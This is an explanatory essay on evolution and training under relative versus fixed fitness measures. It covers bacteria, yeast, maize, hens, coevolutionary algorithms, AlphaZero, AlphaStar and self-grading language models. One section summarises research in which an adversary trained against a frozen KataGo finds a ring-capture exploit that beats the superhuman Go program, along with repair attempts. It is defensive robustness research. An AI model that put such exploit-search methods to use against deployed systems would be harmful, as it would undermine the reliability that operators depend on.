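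A constant extinction rate is weak evidence for the Red Queen mechanism, because random physical disasters would produce one too. The rival view, which the palaeontologist Anthony Barnosky named the Court Jester, holds that changes in climate and geology drive most evolution. Under the Red Queen, evolution continues even when physical conditions stay constant, because rivals keep changing. Under the Court Jester, it should slow down once species have adapted and resume after the next disturbance. Both processes can operate at once, and fossils record them only coarsely, but a laboratory can at least keep physical conditions constant.

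### Bacteria and a frozen ancestor

Richard Lenski began the best-known experiment of this kind in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Every 24 hours, researchers transfer a hundredth of each population to fresh medium with a limited amount of glucose. The bacteria multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 doublings, and stop when the glucose runs out. The researchers also freeze samples at intervals and can revive them later.

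This archive lets researchers measure progress from comparisons. They mix evolved bacteria with the ancestor, let them grow together and record how their ratio changes. Because the ancestor doesn't change, it provides the fixed reference that a pool of ratings needs, so researchers can compare generation 2,000 with generation 20,000 without growing them together.

*Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (Ascensao, Abedi and colleagues, 2025) reports that distinct types have coexisted and evolved together for tens of thousands of generations in some of the populations, so those populations have not simply evolved towards one best type. They kept evolving under constant physical conditions, as the Red Queen hypothesis predicts, though populations slowly approaching a fixed optimum would also keep evolving.

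Ascensao and colleagues tested whether a mutation's advantage is fixed even at the start of such an experiment. They built strains of the ancestor with one or two of five mutations that had repeatedly spread in the first few thousand generations. They then competed pairs of strains, starting with one strain at about 1%, 20%, 80% or 99% of the mixture. In roughly 80% of the pairs, the size of the advantage depended on the mixture. It usually shrank as the fitter strain became more common. In at least two pairs, each strain had the advantage when rare, so the two could coexist indefinitely.

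Part of the explanation is simple. A strain that grows faster than its rival gains on it for as long as there is food. If T is the time until the glucose runs out, the gain over one daily cycle is

s = T × (r_mutant − r_ancestor),

where the r's are growth rates. The more common strain eats most of the glucose, so T is roughly proportional to one over its growth rate. A mutant that grows 10% faster than the ancestor makes the food run out about 9% sooner when it is in the majority, and its daily advantage shrinks by the same proportion. This mechanism can reduce an advantage but not reverse it, so the pairs whose advantage changed sign must interact in some other way. Ascensao and colleagues also saw effects of the mixture in the early hours of growth, long before the glucose ran out, which they have not explained.

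Ascensao and colleagues also checked whether the advantages of A over B and of B over C add up to that of A over C, as Bradley-Terry ratings require. Several combinations of strains clearly departed from this rule, typically by around 20% in either direction. They call every such departure non-transitive, even if the strains form no cycle. Their results still mean that a strain's fitness against the ancestor does not reliably predict its exact advantage over another evolved strain.

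### Yeast that lost to a distant ancestor

A complete reversal, in which descendants lose to an ancestor although each step was an improvement, is much rarer. *Adaptive evolution of nontransitive fitness in yeast* (Buskirk, Rokes and Lang, 2020) reports one from an experiment in which about 600 yeast populations evolved for 1,000 generations in a rich glucose medium. The researchers isolated cells from one population at generations 0, 335 and 1,000 and had them compete in pairs. The intermediate cells were 3.8% fitter than the ancestor, and the late cells were 1.2% fitter than the intermediate cells. The late cells should have beaten the ancestor by about 5%, but they often lost to it.

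The cause was a virus that the ancestral yeast carried. This "killer virus" gives its host a toxin that kills other yeast cells, and immunity to that toxin. It passes only from a cell to its descendants. By generation 335, the population's virus had lost the ability to make the toxin but still provided immunity. By generation 1,000, it provided neither. Meanwhile, the yeast's own genes had acquired mutations that helped it grow. The late cells could beat the intermediate cells, which no longer made the toxin, but the ancestor's toxin killed the late cells.

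More ancestral cells meant more toxin in the medium, so the late cells could win only if they started in large enough numbers. To confirm the explanation, Buskirk and colleagues removed the virus from the ancestor and repeated the contest. The late cells now won by 4.3% at every starting mixture. The yeast's own genes had improved, but the improvement did not protect the late cells from the toxin, which none of their recent rivals had produced.

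Greig and Ono explain that yeast lost the toxin because it was useless against rivals that were all immune, and lost immunity because the toxin had disappeared. This accounts for why nothing prevented the losses, but Buskirk and colleagues found what drove them. When they put different versions of the virus into otherwise identical yeast, neither making the toxin nor carrying the virus detectably harmed the host. Defective viruses spread because they outcompeted working ones among the hundred or so viral particles inside each cell. Buskirk and colleagues showed this by mixing the two kinds within single cells and repeatedly starting new colonies from one cell, which minimizes competition between cells. All the lines lost the ability to kill.

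The conditions for a reversal were common. Of the 142 populations that Buskirk and colleagues tested, about half had lost some or all of their killing ability by generation 1,000, and about 10% had also lost immunity, but the full reversal was demonstrated in only one. Buskirk and colleagues also dispute a similar, earlier claim by Paquin and Adams, who reported four successive takeovers by fitter yeast types in 245 generations. Even the strongest known beneficial mutation in those conditions would need about 150 generations to take over, so Buskirk and colleagues think the earlier experiment compared lineages living side by side, not ancestors and descendants.

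Other evidence suggests that short-term comparisons usually predict long-term success quite well. In *An empirical long-term competition among natural yeast isolates*, Khristich, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) pooled more than 300 wild strains in six media, ran 20 copies of the experiment in each, and continued the longest for about 720 generations. The strains that lasted to the end always came from the top 5% in initial fitness, though which of them won sometimes differed between copies, probably because some acquired helpful new mutations. But Khristich and colleagues left out every strain with an active killer virus, which removed the mechanism behind the reversal that Buskirk and colleagues found.

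A fixed reference can also miss an advantage that matters among actual rivals. Yeast cells can carry one set of chromosomes (haploid) or two (diploid). In an earlier experiment, diploid cells had taken over all ten populations that began as haploids. Gerstein and Otto (2011), in *Cryptic Fitness Advantage*, looked for the reason in one of these populations. They measured the delay before growth, the growth rate and the final yield, and competed both kinds of cell against a common competitor. None of these measurements showed a general advantage for diploids, though diploids from late in the experiment did compete better. Gerstein and Otto suggest that the first diploids had an advantage only while they were rare, which standard fitness assays would not detect. They did not test this directly.

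### Maize and a fixed scale

A breeder also decides which individuals reproduce, but can base the decision on a measurement. In 1896 C. G. Hopkins began selecting maize this way at the University of Illinois, starting with the variety Burr's White. *RNA Interference Can Rebalance the Nitrogen Sink of Maize Seeds* reports that the ears with the most protein became the parents of one line, and those with the least became the parents of another. The experiment also included lines selected for high and low oil content.

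A notice from the period, *The Effects of Selection* (1915), reports that selection had raised protein from 10.9% to 14.83% in one line and lowered it to 7.71% in the other. The later figures come from *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*:

| | Starting population | High line after 100 generations | Low line after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
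| Protein | 8–12% | 32% | 4% |
| Oil | 4–6% | 20% | 1% |

The breeders chose ears by rank, so their selection was as relative in form as natural selection. If a bad summer had lowered the protein content of every ear by two percentage points, they would have picked the same ears. But their measure, unlike that of natural selection, did not change with the maize. An ear with 14% protein in 1896 had as much protein per gram as one with 14% a century later, so the breeders could see how much each line had changed and whether it was still changing.

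The high lines were still responding to selection after 100 generations without any new plants from outside. *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* attributes such long responses to the large number of genes involved. At least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference in oil content, and none accounted for more than 2% of it. If only a few genes had been involved, selection would soon have used up the useful variation.

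Progress did stop in the low lines. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes this to the limits of measurement in the low-oil line and to the plant's physiology in the low-protein line. An ear with almost no oil is hard to distinguish from one with slightly less, so the breeders lost the signal they needed for selection. The low lines still had variation. When the breeders reversed the direction of selection in some of them after about 48 generations, oil and protein rose again quickly.

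Selection on a fixed scale also favours whatever the scale measures, even where that differs from what people want. Total protein, for example, is the wrong measure for anyone who wants more nutritious maize, because maize is a poor source of lysine, an amino acid that people and livestock need. Most of the extra protein in the Illinois high-protein line consisted of zeins, storage proteins that contain no lysine, according to *Proteome balancing of the maize seed for higher nutritional value*. Lysine therefore made up an even smaller fraction of the protein than in ordinary maize.

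### Hens that share a cage

An external measurement can mislead in another way when individuals affect each other's results. A hen may lay more eggs because she is healthy, or because she keeps her cage mates away from the food. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, separate the two influences with a formula. In a cage of n hens, the total effect of a hen's genes on the flock is

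A_D + (n − 1) A_S,

where A_D is their effect on her own egg count and A_S is their effect on the count of each cage mate. Suppose that an aggressive hen in a cage of nine lays five extra eggs and costs each of the other eight one egg. Her total effect is 5 − 8 = −3. A breeder who picks the best layers will choose her, and if all the hens in the next generation are like her, each lays fewer eggs than before.

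Scoring whole cages solves this problem, since a hen's harm to her cage mates then counts against her. In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir housed each family of White Leghorn hens together and kept or rejected the family as a unit. The hens could peck each other to death, and 68% of the second generation died within a year. By the sixth generation, annual mortality had fallen to 8.8%, and eggs per hen housed had risen from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

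An unselected control line had almost the same mortality, 9.1%, but its hens lived alone. The selected hens had therefore become about as safe in shared cages as ordinary hens were alone. Muir had no line of individually selected hens, so his experiment doesn't directly show how much better selecting by cage is. Because the control hens did not share cages, we also can't rule out that changed conditions in the group cages contributed to the result.

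*Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes an experiment that directly compared two lines of Japanese quail, both selected for body weight at six weeks under restricted feeding. In the first line, the breeders considered only a bird's genetic effect on its own weight. In the second, they also counted its effect on its cage mates' weight. After 23 rounds of selection, the first line had gained no weight, and deaths had increased by 0.32 per hatch. The second line had gained 0.52 grams per hatch (standard error 0.25), a modest and somewhat uncertain gain. Ellen and colleagues cite a stronger effect in flour beetles, where selecting individuals for larger populations made the next generation's population smaller.

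Both quail lines were scored on the same external scale, grams of body weight, and differed only in whose weight counted towards a bird's score. Group selection is efficient only if the members of a group are closely enough related. Choosing whole families also increases inbreeding, so Ellen and colleagues recommend combining group selection with rules that limit how many relatives become parents.

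## Opponents as the yardstick in coevolution and self-play

No instrument measures how well a program plays chess or a robot escapes a pursuer, so engineers who want to improve such skills often score candidates by their results against each other. In competitive coevolution, two populations usually evolve together, and a candidate's chance of reproducing depends on how it does against current members of the other population. Self-play applies the same idea to a single system that competes with copies of itself.

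W. Daniel Hillis introduced coevolution to computing in 1990, when he evolved sorting networks, which put a list of numbers in order through a fixed series of comparisons. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015) reports that a network gained fitness for each test list it sorted correctly, and a list gained fitness each time it made a network fail. The lists therefore became harder as the networks improved, without anyone choosing harder ones.

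A candidate's subjective fitness is its score against the opponents it happens to meet. Its objective fitness is its quality on a fixed scale, which is what the engineer wants to raise. Subjective fitness is a relative signal, though part of it can be external. When sorting networks coevolve with test lists, for instance, whether a network sorts a list correctly doesn't depend on what either population has evolved to do, but the populations determine which lists the network faces.

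### Number games

In chess, computing a player's objective fitness would require games against every possible opponent. Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, therefore invented "number games", in which both kinds of fitness are easy to compute. In the simplest one, a player is a whole number from 0 to 100 and the larger number wins. The number itself is the player's objective fitness, but selection uses only the share of sampled opponents that the player beats. Richter (2014), in *Codynamic Fitness Landscapes of Coevolutionary Minimal Substrates*, writes this as

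f_sub(x) = (number of sampled opponents below x) / μ,

where μ is the size of the sample. A player with the number 40 scores 1 against opponents with 10, 20 and 30, and 0 against opponents with 50, 60 and 70. The two kinds of fitness agree if the sample is large and its members are spread evenly over the whole scale. In a real run the opponents come from an evolving population, so they tend to bunch together.

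The relative signal can still be enough for players to improve. Noble's lecture notes *Co-evolutionary Design II* describe a run with two populations of 25, in which each player met 15 opponents. Both populations reached the maximum. Watson and Pollack then changed the game in small ways, and each change broke the link between winning and improving.

### When one side wins everything

When each player met only one opponent instead of 15, one population periodically won every contest. All its members then had the same perfect score and all members of the other population had zero, so selection had no differences to act on within either population. The same thing happens in GRPO when the answers in a group are all right or all wrong.

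The stronger population is much less likely to win every contest when each member faces more opponents. For a rough calculation, suppose that its members win 95% of their contests and that the contests are independent. If each of the 25 members faces one opponent, the probability that they all win is 0.95^25, or about 28%. If each faces 15 opponents, the probability that they win all 375 contests is less than one in 200 million.

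Losing the signal can reverse progress as well as stop it, as Cartlidge and Bullock found with a similar game in *Caring versus Sharing*. Their players were strings of 100 binary digits, and the string with more ones won. Two populations of 25, called hosts and parasites, competed, with each player meeting five opponents. Mutations in the hosts produced ones and zeros equally often, while three quarters of the mutations in the parasites produced ones. In a typical run the parasites soon beat every host they met, which ended selection in both populations. Both then drifted down towards the number of ones that mutation alone produces, which is 50 for hosts and 75 for parasites. One such period lasted from about generation 250 to generation 500, and ended only when an unusually large mutation happened to make a host competitive again.

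Their remedy is to stop rewarding parasites for winning everything. If x is a parasite's win rate divided by that of the best parasite, its fitness becomes

f(x) = 2x/λ − x²/λ².

Fitness is highest at x = λ. With λ = 0.75, a parasite that wins three quarters as often as the best one has a fitness of 1, and the best one has only 0.89. Parasites that sometimes lose therefore leave more offspring, and their losses show which hosts are better. When Cartlidge and Bullock repeated the run with the same random numbers and switched to this rule at generation 250, the second period of drift did not occur, and both populations reached higher levels than either did without contact. If λ is too low, the populations stay in contact but stop short of the best solutions. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, cite an attempt to reward opponents for producing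 varied scores, which failed because such opponents were rarely challenging.

### Specialists and cycles

In another version of the game, each player has ten numbers, and objective fitness means being high on all of them. A contest depends only on the number on which the two players differ most. For example, a specialist with a 9 in one position and a 4 in the other nine has a total of 45, while a generalist with a 6 in every position has a total of 60. The specialist still wins, because the two differ most in the position where it has a 9 and the generalist has a 6. Noble reports that populations in this game improved a few numbers at a time and never produced true generalists. Selection does not act on a number that is not deciding contests, so mutation can erode it.

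Cycles appear when the contest depends instead on the number on which the two players are closest. *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, by Funes and Pujals, gives an example with three players, each with two numbers. The players are (3, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 0), after a shift that removes negative numbers without changing any result.

| Contest | Differences | Deciding number | Winner |
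|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) against (0, 2) | 3 and 1 | Second | (0, 2) |
| (0, 2) against (1, 0) | 1 and 2 | First | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) against (3, 1) | 2 and 1 | Second | (3, 1) |

A program that starts at (3, 1) and always adopts the player that beats it moves to (0, 2) and then to (1, 0). Its total falls from 4 to 2 to 1, even though each new player beats the previous one. The next step takes it back to (3, 1). In the ten-number version, according to Noble, selection pushed objective fitness down further than random drift would have.

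Cycles do not by themselves prevent progress. Funes and Pujals studied the simplest possible coevolutionary algorithm, which randomly mutates the current player and keeps the mutant if it wins. They proved that the algorithm's long-run behaviour depends on the average winning mutation. If this average points towards players that beat the current one, the algorithm advances at a constant average speed and escapes its earlier rivals for good. This happens in the two-number game above, where half of the winning mutations raise both numbers and the other half raise one number slightly but lower the other by more. For mutations drawn evenly from a circle of radius 1, the average winning mutation raises each number by about 0.12.

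In other games, beating the current player doesn't reliably lead to improvement. If the winning mutations cancel out exactly, the algorithm wanders at random, and choosing the best of many mutants doesn't help. Funes and Pujals note that almost no game meets this condition. If the winning mutations instead point on average towards players that lose to the current one, each step is a win, but the chance of losing to a distant ancestor approaches 100%. The proofs by Funes and Pujals assume that the rules look the same from every position and that the numbers have no upper limit. When they added a limit, the algorithm approached the best player but never settled on it, because the share of winning mutations shrinks to zero near that player.

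These toy games may be more representative than they look. Bucci and Pollack proved in *Geometrical Aspects of Co-evolution* that a large class of coevolution problems can be rewritten as games in which players are points in space and larger coordinates are better. Their result doesn't show which of the failures a given problem will have.

### Checking progress against past and unseen opponents

Without an objective scale, a researcher cannot judge progress from the scores during a run. A steady score may mean that both sides have stopped improving or that both are improving equally fast, the ambiguity behind the Red Queen hypothesis. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (Richter, 2015) illustrates the problem with a tournament of five players. One player wins all four of its games, one loses all four, and the remaining three beat each other in a circle. A researcher cannot tell from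 these results whether the winner is good or the others are poor. The three players in the circle start and finish with equal Elo ratings, so the circle is not visible in the ratings.

The usual remedy is to save players during the run and have them play each other later. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of progress. Local progress is improvement against current opponents, historical progress is against opponents from earlier generations, and global progress is against all possible opponents. Only global progress corresponds to objective fitness. Researchers estimate it by testing saved players against opponents they have never met, taken from later generations or from a separate run of the same experiment.

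Such tests can miss failures if researchers save too few members of each generation. In *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, Bader-Natal and Pollack criticise the common practice of saving only the best member, because the results then depend on how the researcher defines "best" and show little about the rest of the population. They compare whole populations instead, which let them distinguish a real arms race from cycling and from a loss of contact between the populations. This requires many more contests. For 1,000 generations of two populations of 25, comparing champions takes about a million contests, while comparing whole populations takes 625 million. Saving only every tenth generation reduces the larger number to 6.25 million.

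Fixed opponents from outside the population can also serve as a reference, as the frozen ancestor does in the bacteria experiment. According to Casas, Noble and Watson added hand-written poker strategies to a population of evolving players. These strategies were not especially good, but they never changed.

### Predators and prey over 150,000 generations

Simione and Nolfi used these tests on simulated wheeled robots. Small neural networks controlled the robots, and evolution adjusted the networks' connection strengths. A predator scored more the sooner it touched the prey, the prey scored more the longer it avoided being touched, and the two scores always added up to 1.

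Earlier experiments of this kind had mostly ended in cycles. Simione and Nolfi's explanation is that evolution keeps "opportunistic" changes, which help against current opponents but hurt against others. Their algorithm filters these changes out much as machine-learning engineers guard against overfitting, by testing on data that were not used in training:

1. Each population has 80 members. The algorithm selects ten opponents that differ in which rivals can beat them, and the ten robots that do best against those opponents.
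2. For 100 generations, the ten robots evolve against the ten opponents only.
3. The algorithm then tests the ten evolved robots and the original 80 against all 80 opponents. Results against strong opponents count for more.
4. The best 80 of these 90 robots form the new population. A robot that improved against the ten training opponents but got worse against the other 70 is likely to drop out.

The two populations take turns at evolving. Simione and Nolfi ran the experiment five times, for 150,000 generations each.

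| Robots of generation 150,000 | Score against contemporaries | Score against opponents of generation 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Prey | about 0.75 | about 0.9 |
| Predators | about 0.25 | about 0.6 |

The first row holds the prey constant and changes the predators, so it shows that late predators are harder for these prey than early ones were, but not that the prey improved. The late predators could also have been specialized, since they had been evolving against prey much like these.

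Holding the opponents constant gives better evidence. Prey from generation 120,000 did significantly better against the predators of generation 150,000 than prey from generation 70,000 or earlier. Predators from generation 80,000 did significantly better against the final prey than predators from generation 30,000 or earlier, but later predators showed no further clear gain by this test. None of the robots compared had met the final opponents, so the gains were not a response to those particular rivals. The exact generations are uncertain because the statistics rest on five runs and many comparisons.

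Coevolution alone did not produce these gains. In a control experiment with ordinary coevolution, every robot faced all 80 opponents in every generation, with no separation between training and validation. The robots showed no overall historical or global progress in 150,000 generations, even though they met more opponents at a time. A simplified version of the full algorithm kept the validation step but chose opponents only for their strength and gave strong opponents no extra weight. This version made progress, but robots from the full algorithm scored better against its robots than against each other.

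### The hall of fame

An older remedy is to include past opponents in training. In the 1990s, Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed a "hall of fame", an archive of the best member of every generation. New candidates compete against the archive as well as current rivals, so they can no longer succeed by rediscovering a strategy that beats current rivals but loses to earlier ones. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the archive contains equal numbers of all three moves, each move wins against it as often as it loses, so switching moves doesn't improve the score.

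An archive of past opponents protects against forgetting, but it contains only opponents that evolution has already found. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano tested this method on predator and prey robots in 1998. Robots that evolved against the whole archive got steadily better at beating it, but Simione and Nolfi report that they were less effective than robots evolved without one. This is partly because each new opponent counts for less as the archive grows. If the archive gains one member per generation and all members count equally, the newest opponent supplies 10% of the score after ten generations and 0.1% after a thousand. Candidates are then under less pressure to counter new strategies, and they overfit to the old ones.

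Random opponents avoid overfitting to an archive, but they do not get stronger. In Othello experiments by Samothrakis and colleagues, random opponents produced much weaker players than a small archive that admitted a new player only if it beat every existing member. Simione and Nolfi note that this rule works only in games without chance, because in other games a player could get in by luck.

In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) use a single long-lived opponent, which they call a marker. A candidate's score combines its result against the marker with its average result against current rivals, and the algorithm replaces the marker only when a candidate does well enough on both. On a version of rock-paper-scissors with 100 options, this method ended closer to the game's equilibrium than the six alternatives they tested, but other methods came closer on versions with three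 options and with 1,000.

Rewarding variety for its own sake has helped less. Gomes and colleagues ran a predator-prey task 30 times with a hall of fame, and in 23 runs the predators converged on simply chasing at full speed. Rewarding robots for unusual behaviour produced ambushers and other new types. The best predators were about as good as before, but when both populations evolved for novelty alone, the best prey scored 0.37 instead of 0.50.

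### How AlphaZero turns search into a training signal

Self-play's first great success was TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of the early 1990s, which learned by playing against itself and came close to the level of the best human players. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair reproduced some of this success with a much cruder method, which randomly changed a network and kept the changes that won. They attributed TD-Gammon's success more to backgammon and the structure of the learning task than to the learning algorithm.

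AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at the company DeepMind described in *Science* in 2018, has a much richer signal than wins and losses. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move and a value v between −1 and 1, which predicts the result. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Before each move, the program explores 800 lines of play from the current position. It favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the network considers likely but the search has rarely tried.
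2. At the end of each line, the network estimates the value of the new position. If the game is over at that point, the rules supply the true result instead. The program adds this value to the running average of every move on the line.
3. The program converts the number of times it explored each move into a probability π, and chooses its move accordingly.
4. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
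5. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities p come closer to π and its value v comes closer to z. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, it minimises (z − v)² − Σ π log p.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 30%. The search finds that A loses a piece five moves later and uses 700 of its 800 lines on B. The training target for B is then 87.5%, and the network learns to favor B in similar positions without searching. The next search starts from the improved network, so it can use its 800 lines on better moves.

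The loop depends on search playing better than the network alone. DeepMind measured the difference in AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program of the same design that played only Go. The network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Search adds no new data. As in Zenil's example of the string with a single 1, computation makes use of information that the rules already contain.

| Part of the signal | Origin |
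|---|---|
| Legal moves and the positions they lead to | External, from the rules |
| The winner of a finished game | External, from the rules |
| The value of an unfinished position | Internal, from the network |
| The opponent, and so the positions that occur | Internal, from the network |
| The move probabilities that the network learns from | Mixed, from a search that uses both rules and network |

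The external parts correct many of the errors in the internal ones. If the network overestimates a position, the games that pass through it end in losses, and z pulls the value down. This corrects only the positions that occur in training and others that the network treats as similar.

DeepMind needed outside opponents to measure AlphaZero's strength because a program's results against itself don't show how strong it is. In a 1,000-game chess match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

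### The transitive and cyclic parts of a game

Beating the previous version proves improvement only if the game has a suitable structure. David Balduzzi and colleagues at DeepMind made this precise in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), by splitting any such game into two parts. Write f(A, B) for A's advantage over B, measured for example in average points won, so that f(B, A) = −f(A, B). In a purely transitive game every player has a rating r, and

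f(A, B) = r(A) − r(B).

Any set of results can be written in exactly one way as the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) identifies this split with the Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition, a standard tool from physics. When everyone has played everyone, a player's rating is its average advantage over the whole field, with its advantage over itself counted as zero. In a purely cyclic game, this average is zero for every player.

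In rock-paper-scissors, each move scores +1 against one rival, −1 against the other and 0 against itself. All three moves therefore have a rating of zero, so the game has no transitive part and is entirely cyclic. A program that starts by playing only rock and trains against itself learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. It beats its previous version every time, but its rating stays at zero.

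Most games have both transitive and cyclic parts. Suppose program A has an advantage of 2 over B, B has an advantage of 2 over C, and A has an advantage of 1 over C. The ratings of A, B and C are then 1, 0 and −1.

| Pairing | Advantage | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | −1 | −2 | 1 |

These results look like an ordinary ranking, with A above B and B above C, but they already contain a cyclic part. If that part were three times as large, A would have an advantage of 4 over B, B an advantage of 4 over C, and C an advantage of 1 over A, although all the ratings would stay the same.

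Cycles tend to be hard to see among similar players. Cebra and Strang prove that as a population becomes more uniform, the transitive and cyclic parts both shrink, but the cyclic part usually shrinks faster. If the players become ten times more alike, the squared size of the transitive part falls about a hundredfold, and that of the cyclic part falls at least ten-thousandfold. This happens because any smooth function is close to a straight slope over a short enough distance, and a straight slope ranks all the players. The result fails where the slope is zero, as it can be at a balanced equilibrium, so cycles can survive there.

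This also applies to self-play training, although Cebra and Strang do not make that connection. Successive versions of a program are usually very similar, so their results against each other can form a consistent ranking even in a game with large cycles. Finding the cycles requires testing them against a player with a very different strategy.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time, has many such cycles. An early attack beats a player who focuses on building a strong economy, a good defence beats the early attack, and the strong economy beats a player who invested too much in defence. In a 2019 *Nature* paper on AlphaStar, a program that plays the game, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind compared several ways of choosing its training opponents. They found that agents trained by plain self-play reached a high Elo rating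 but were more likely to forget how to beat earlier versions.

AlphaStar therefore trained in a league, which kept frozen copies of its past players and contained three kinds of learning programs:

- **Main agents** are the ones that DeepMind wanted to make strong. They played partly against themselves and partly against the frozen copies, and met the opponents that beat them most often more frequently than the others.
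- **Main exploiters** played against the main agents and looked for their weaknesses. They did not have to be good against anyone else.
- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that the whole league had trouble with.

The frozen copies serve as a hall of fame. The exploiters search for opponents that the main agents have not yet faced, which an archive cannot do. An exploiter that wins with a strange attack is useful even if any other player could stop that attack, because the main agents then have to learn a defence.

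AlphaStar's first players also learned from human games, which gave the league strategies that self-play might not have discovered. The final version ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's public server. This tested it against opponents from outside the league with different habits, though they had only a limited number of games to study its weaknesses.

### The strategy that beat superhuman Go programs

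Cebra and Strang note that Go has a reputation as a highly transitive game, in which the better player normally wins. Go players therefore had little reason to expect large cycles. KataGo, a freely available program trained much like AlphaZero, plays far better than any human professional.

Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that KataGo could lose to a weak player. They froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary played against KataGo instead of itself, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of these games while KataGo was searching deeply enough to be superhuman.

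The adversary lets KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surrounds it. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, and the capture decides the game. Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, because its play is otherwise poor. KataGo beats those same amateurs, so the results form a cycle. A strong human player learned the method and used it without a computer's help, and it also worked against other leading Go programs.

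Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), each of which produced a different Go program. The first, already made by KataGo's developers, added positions from the attack to its training. The second alternated between training new adversaries and training KataGo to resist them. For the third, the team built a program on a different kind of neural network. The first two repairs worked well against known attacks. But new adversaries trained against each program won 91% of their games against the first program, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most of the successful attacks were again variations on the ring.

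The new network's failure suggests that the cause is the training rather than one particular design. Repeated rounds of attack and repair have the same limitation as a hall of fame, since the program learns to answer the attacks in its training set and the next adversary searches for one that is missing. Go also has far too many positions for a defender to practise them all. The attacker needs only one pattern that the defender misjudges, and can play against a frozen copy of the defender until it finds one.

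KataGo's rating accurately reflected the games it was based on. In millions of games against itself, no opponent set out to surround a ring of stones, so KataGo's misjudgement of such positions almost never led to a loss, and training did not correct it. The rules of Go would have scored every such loss correctly, but only if an opponent had produced the position.

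## Models that grade their own answers

The rules of Go determine who has won even when both players misjudge the position. A language model answering a question without an answer key has no such external check, and the simplest substitute is to have the model grade its own answers. Training on all its outputs would only reinforce what the model already does, so any improvement has to come from the grades. The grades don't have to be very accurate, but the model must be more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one.

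### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much such grading is worth. Let f(y | x) be the probability that a model gives answer y to question x. A grader gives the answer a score û(x, y), and a function w turns the score into a weight, such as 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. Filtering by these weights produces a new distribution,

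f_w(y | x) = f(y | x) × w(û(x, y)) / w̄(x),

where w̄(x) is the average weight for that question. If J is average quality measured against the true answers, the generation-verification gap is

gap = J(f_w) − J(f).

The grader can be another model, but in self-improvement the model f grades its own answers. A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap. They divide the gain on each question by the largest possible gain, then average over the questions.

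Suppose 40% of a model's answers are right, and it accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it keeps 32 right and 18 wrong, so 64% of the kept answers are right. The gap between the kept answers and the original ones is 24 points. The largest possible gain was 60 points, so the relative gap is 24/60, or 40%. For a single question, the gap is also Cov(w, u)/w̄, where w is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one, w̄ is the mean of w, and u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the selection term of the Price equation, with correctness as the trait.

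Now suppose the model trains on the kept answers until it reproduces them exactly, and it always grades a given answer the same way. A second round of filtering then removes nothing, because the new model produces only answers that it accepts, including the 36% that are wrong. If the grader instead made fresh random mistakes each time, a second round would raise accuracy to 83%. Repeated filtering therefore removes wrong answers that the grader accepts by chance, but not those it accepts every time.

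Adding a second grading method that misses different errors can remove some of the remaining errors. Song and colleagues had the same model grade answers in different ways and kept only the answers that passed every test. For a Qwen-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, one method alone had a gap of 5.3 points and another had 2.8, while the two combined had 7.7.

### Mathematics, Sudoku and trivia

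Song and colleagues tested Qwen, Llama and Yi base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. Newer models have since replaced these, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and graded each answer once. In one method, the grade was the probability the model assigned to the word "Correct". In another, the model reasoned before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10.

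On school mathematics, the smallest models had gaps of zero or less with nearly every method, even though they solved some of the problems. With the better grading methods, the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used to train the model. The absolute gap showed no such trend, since stronger models have less room to improve. When Song and colleagues paired different models, stronger graders increased the gap. Stronger answerers reduced it, because their mistakes are harder to spot.

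Two other tasks show how much the gap depends on the subject. The trivia test used 3,610 questions. The Sudoku test used 288 four-by-four puzzles, in which every row, column and block must contain the numbers 1 to 4.

| Qwen-2 model | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 13.9% | 0.04 points | 0.6% | 0.04 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 points | 2.1% | −0.1 points |
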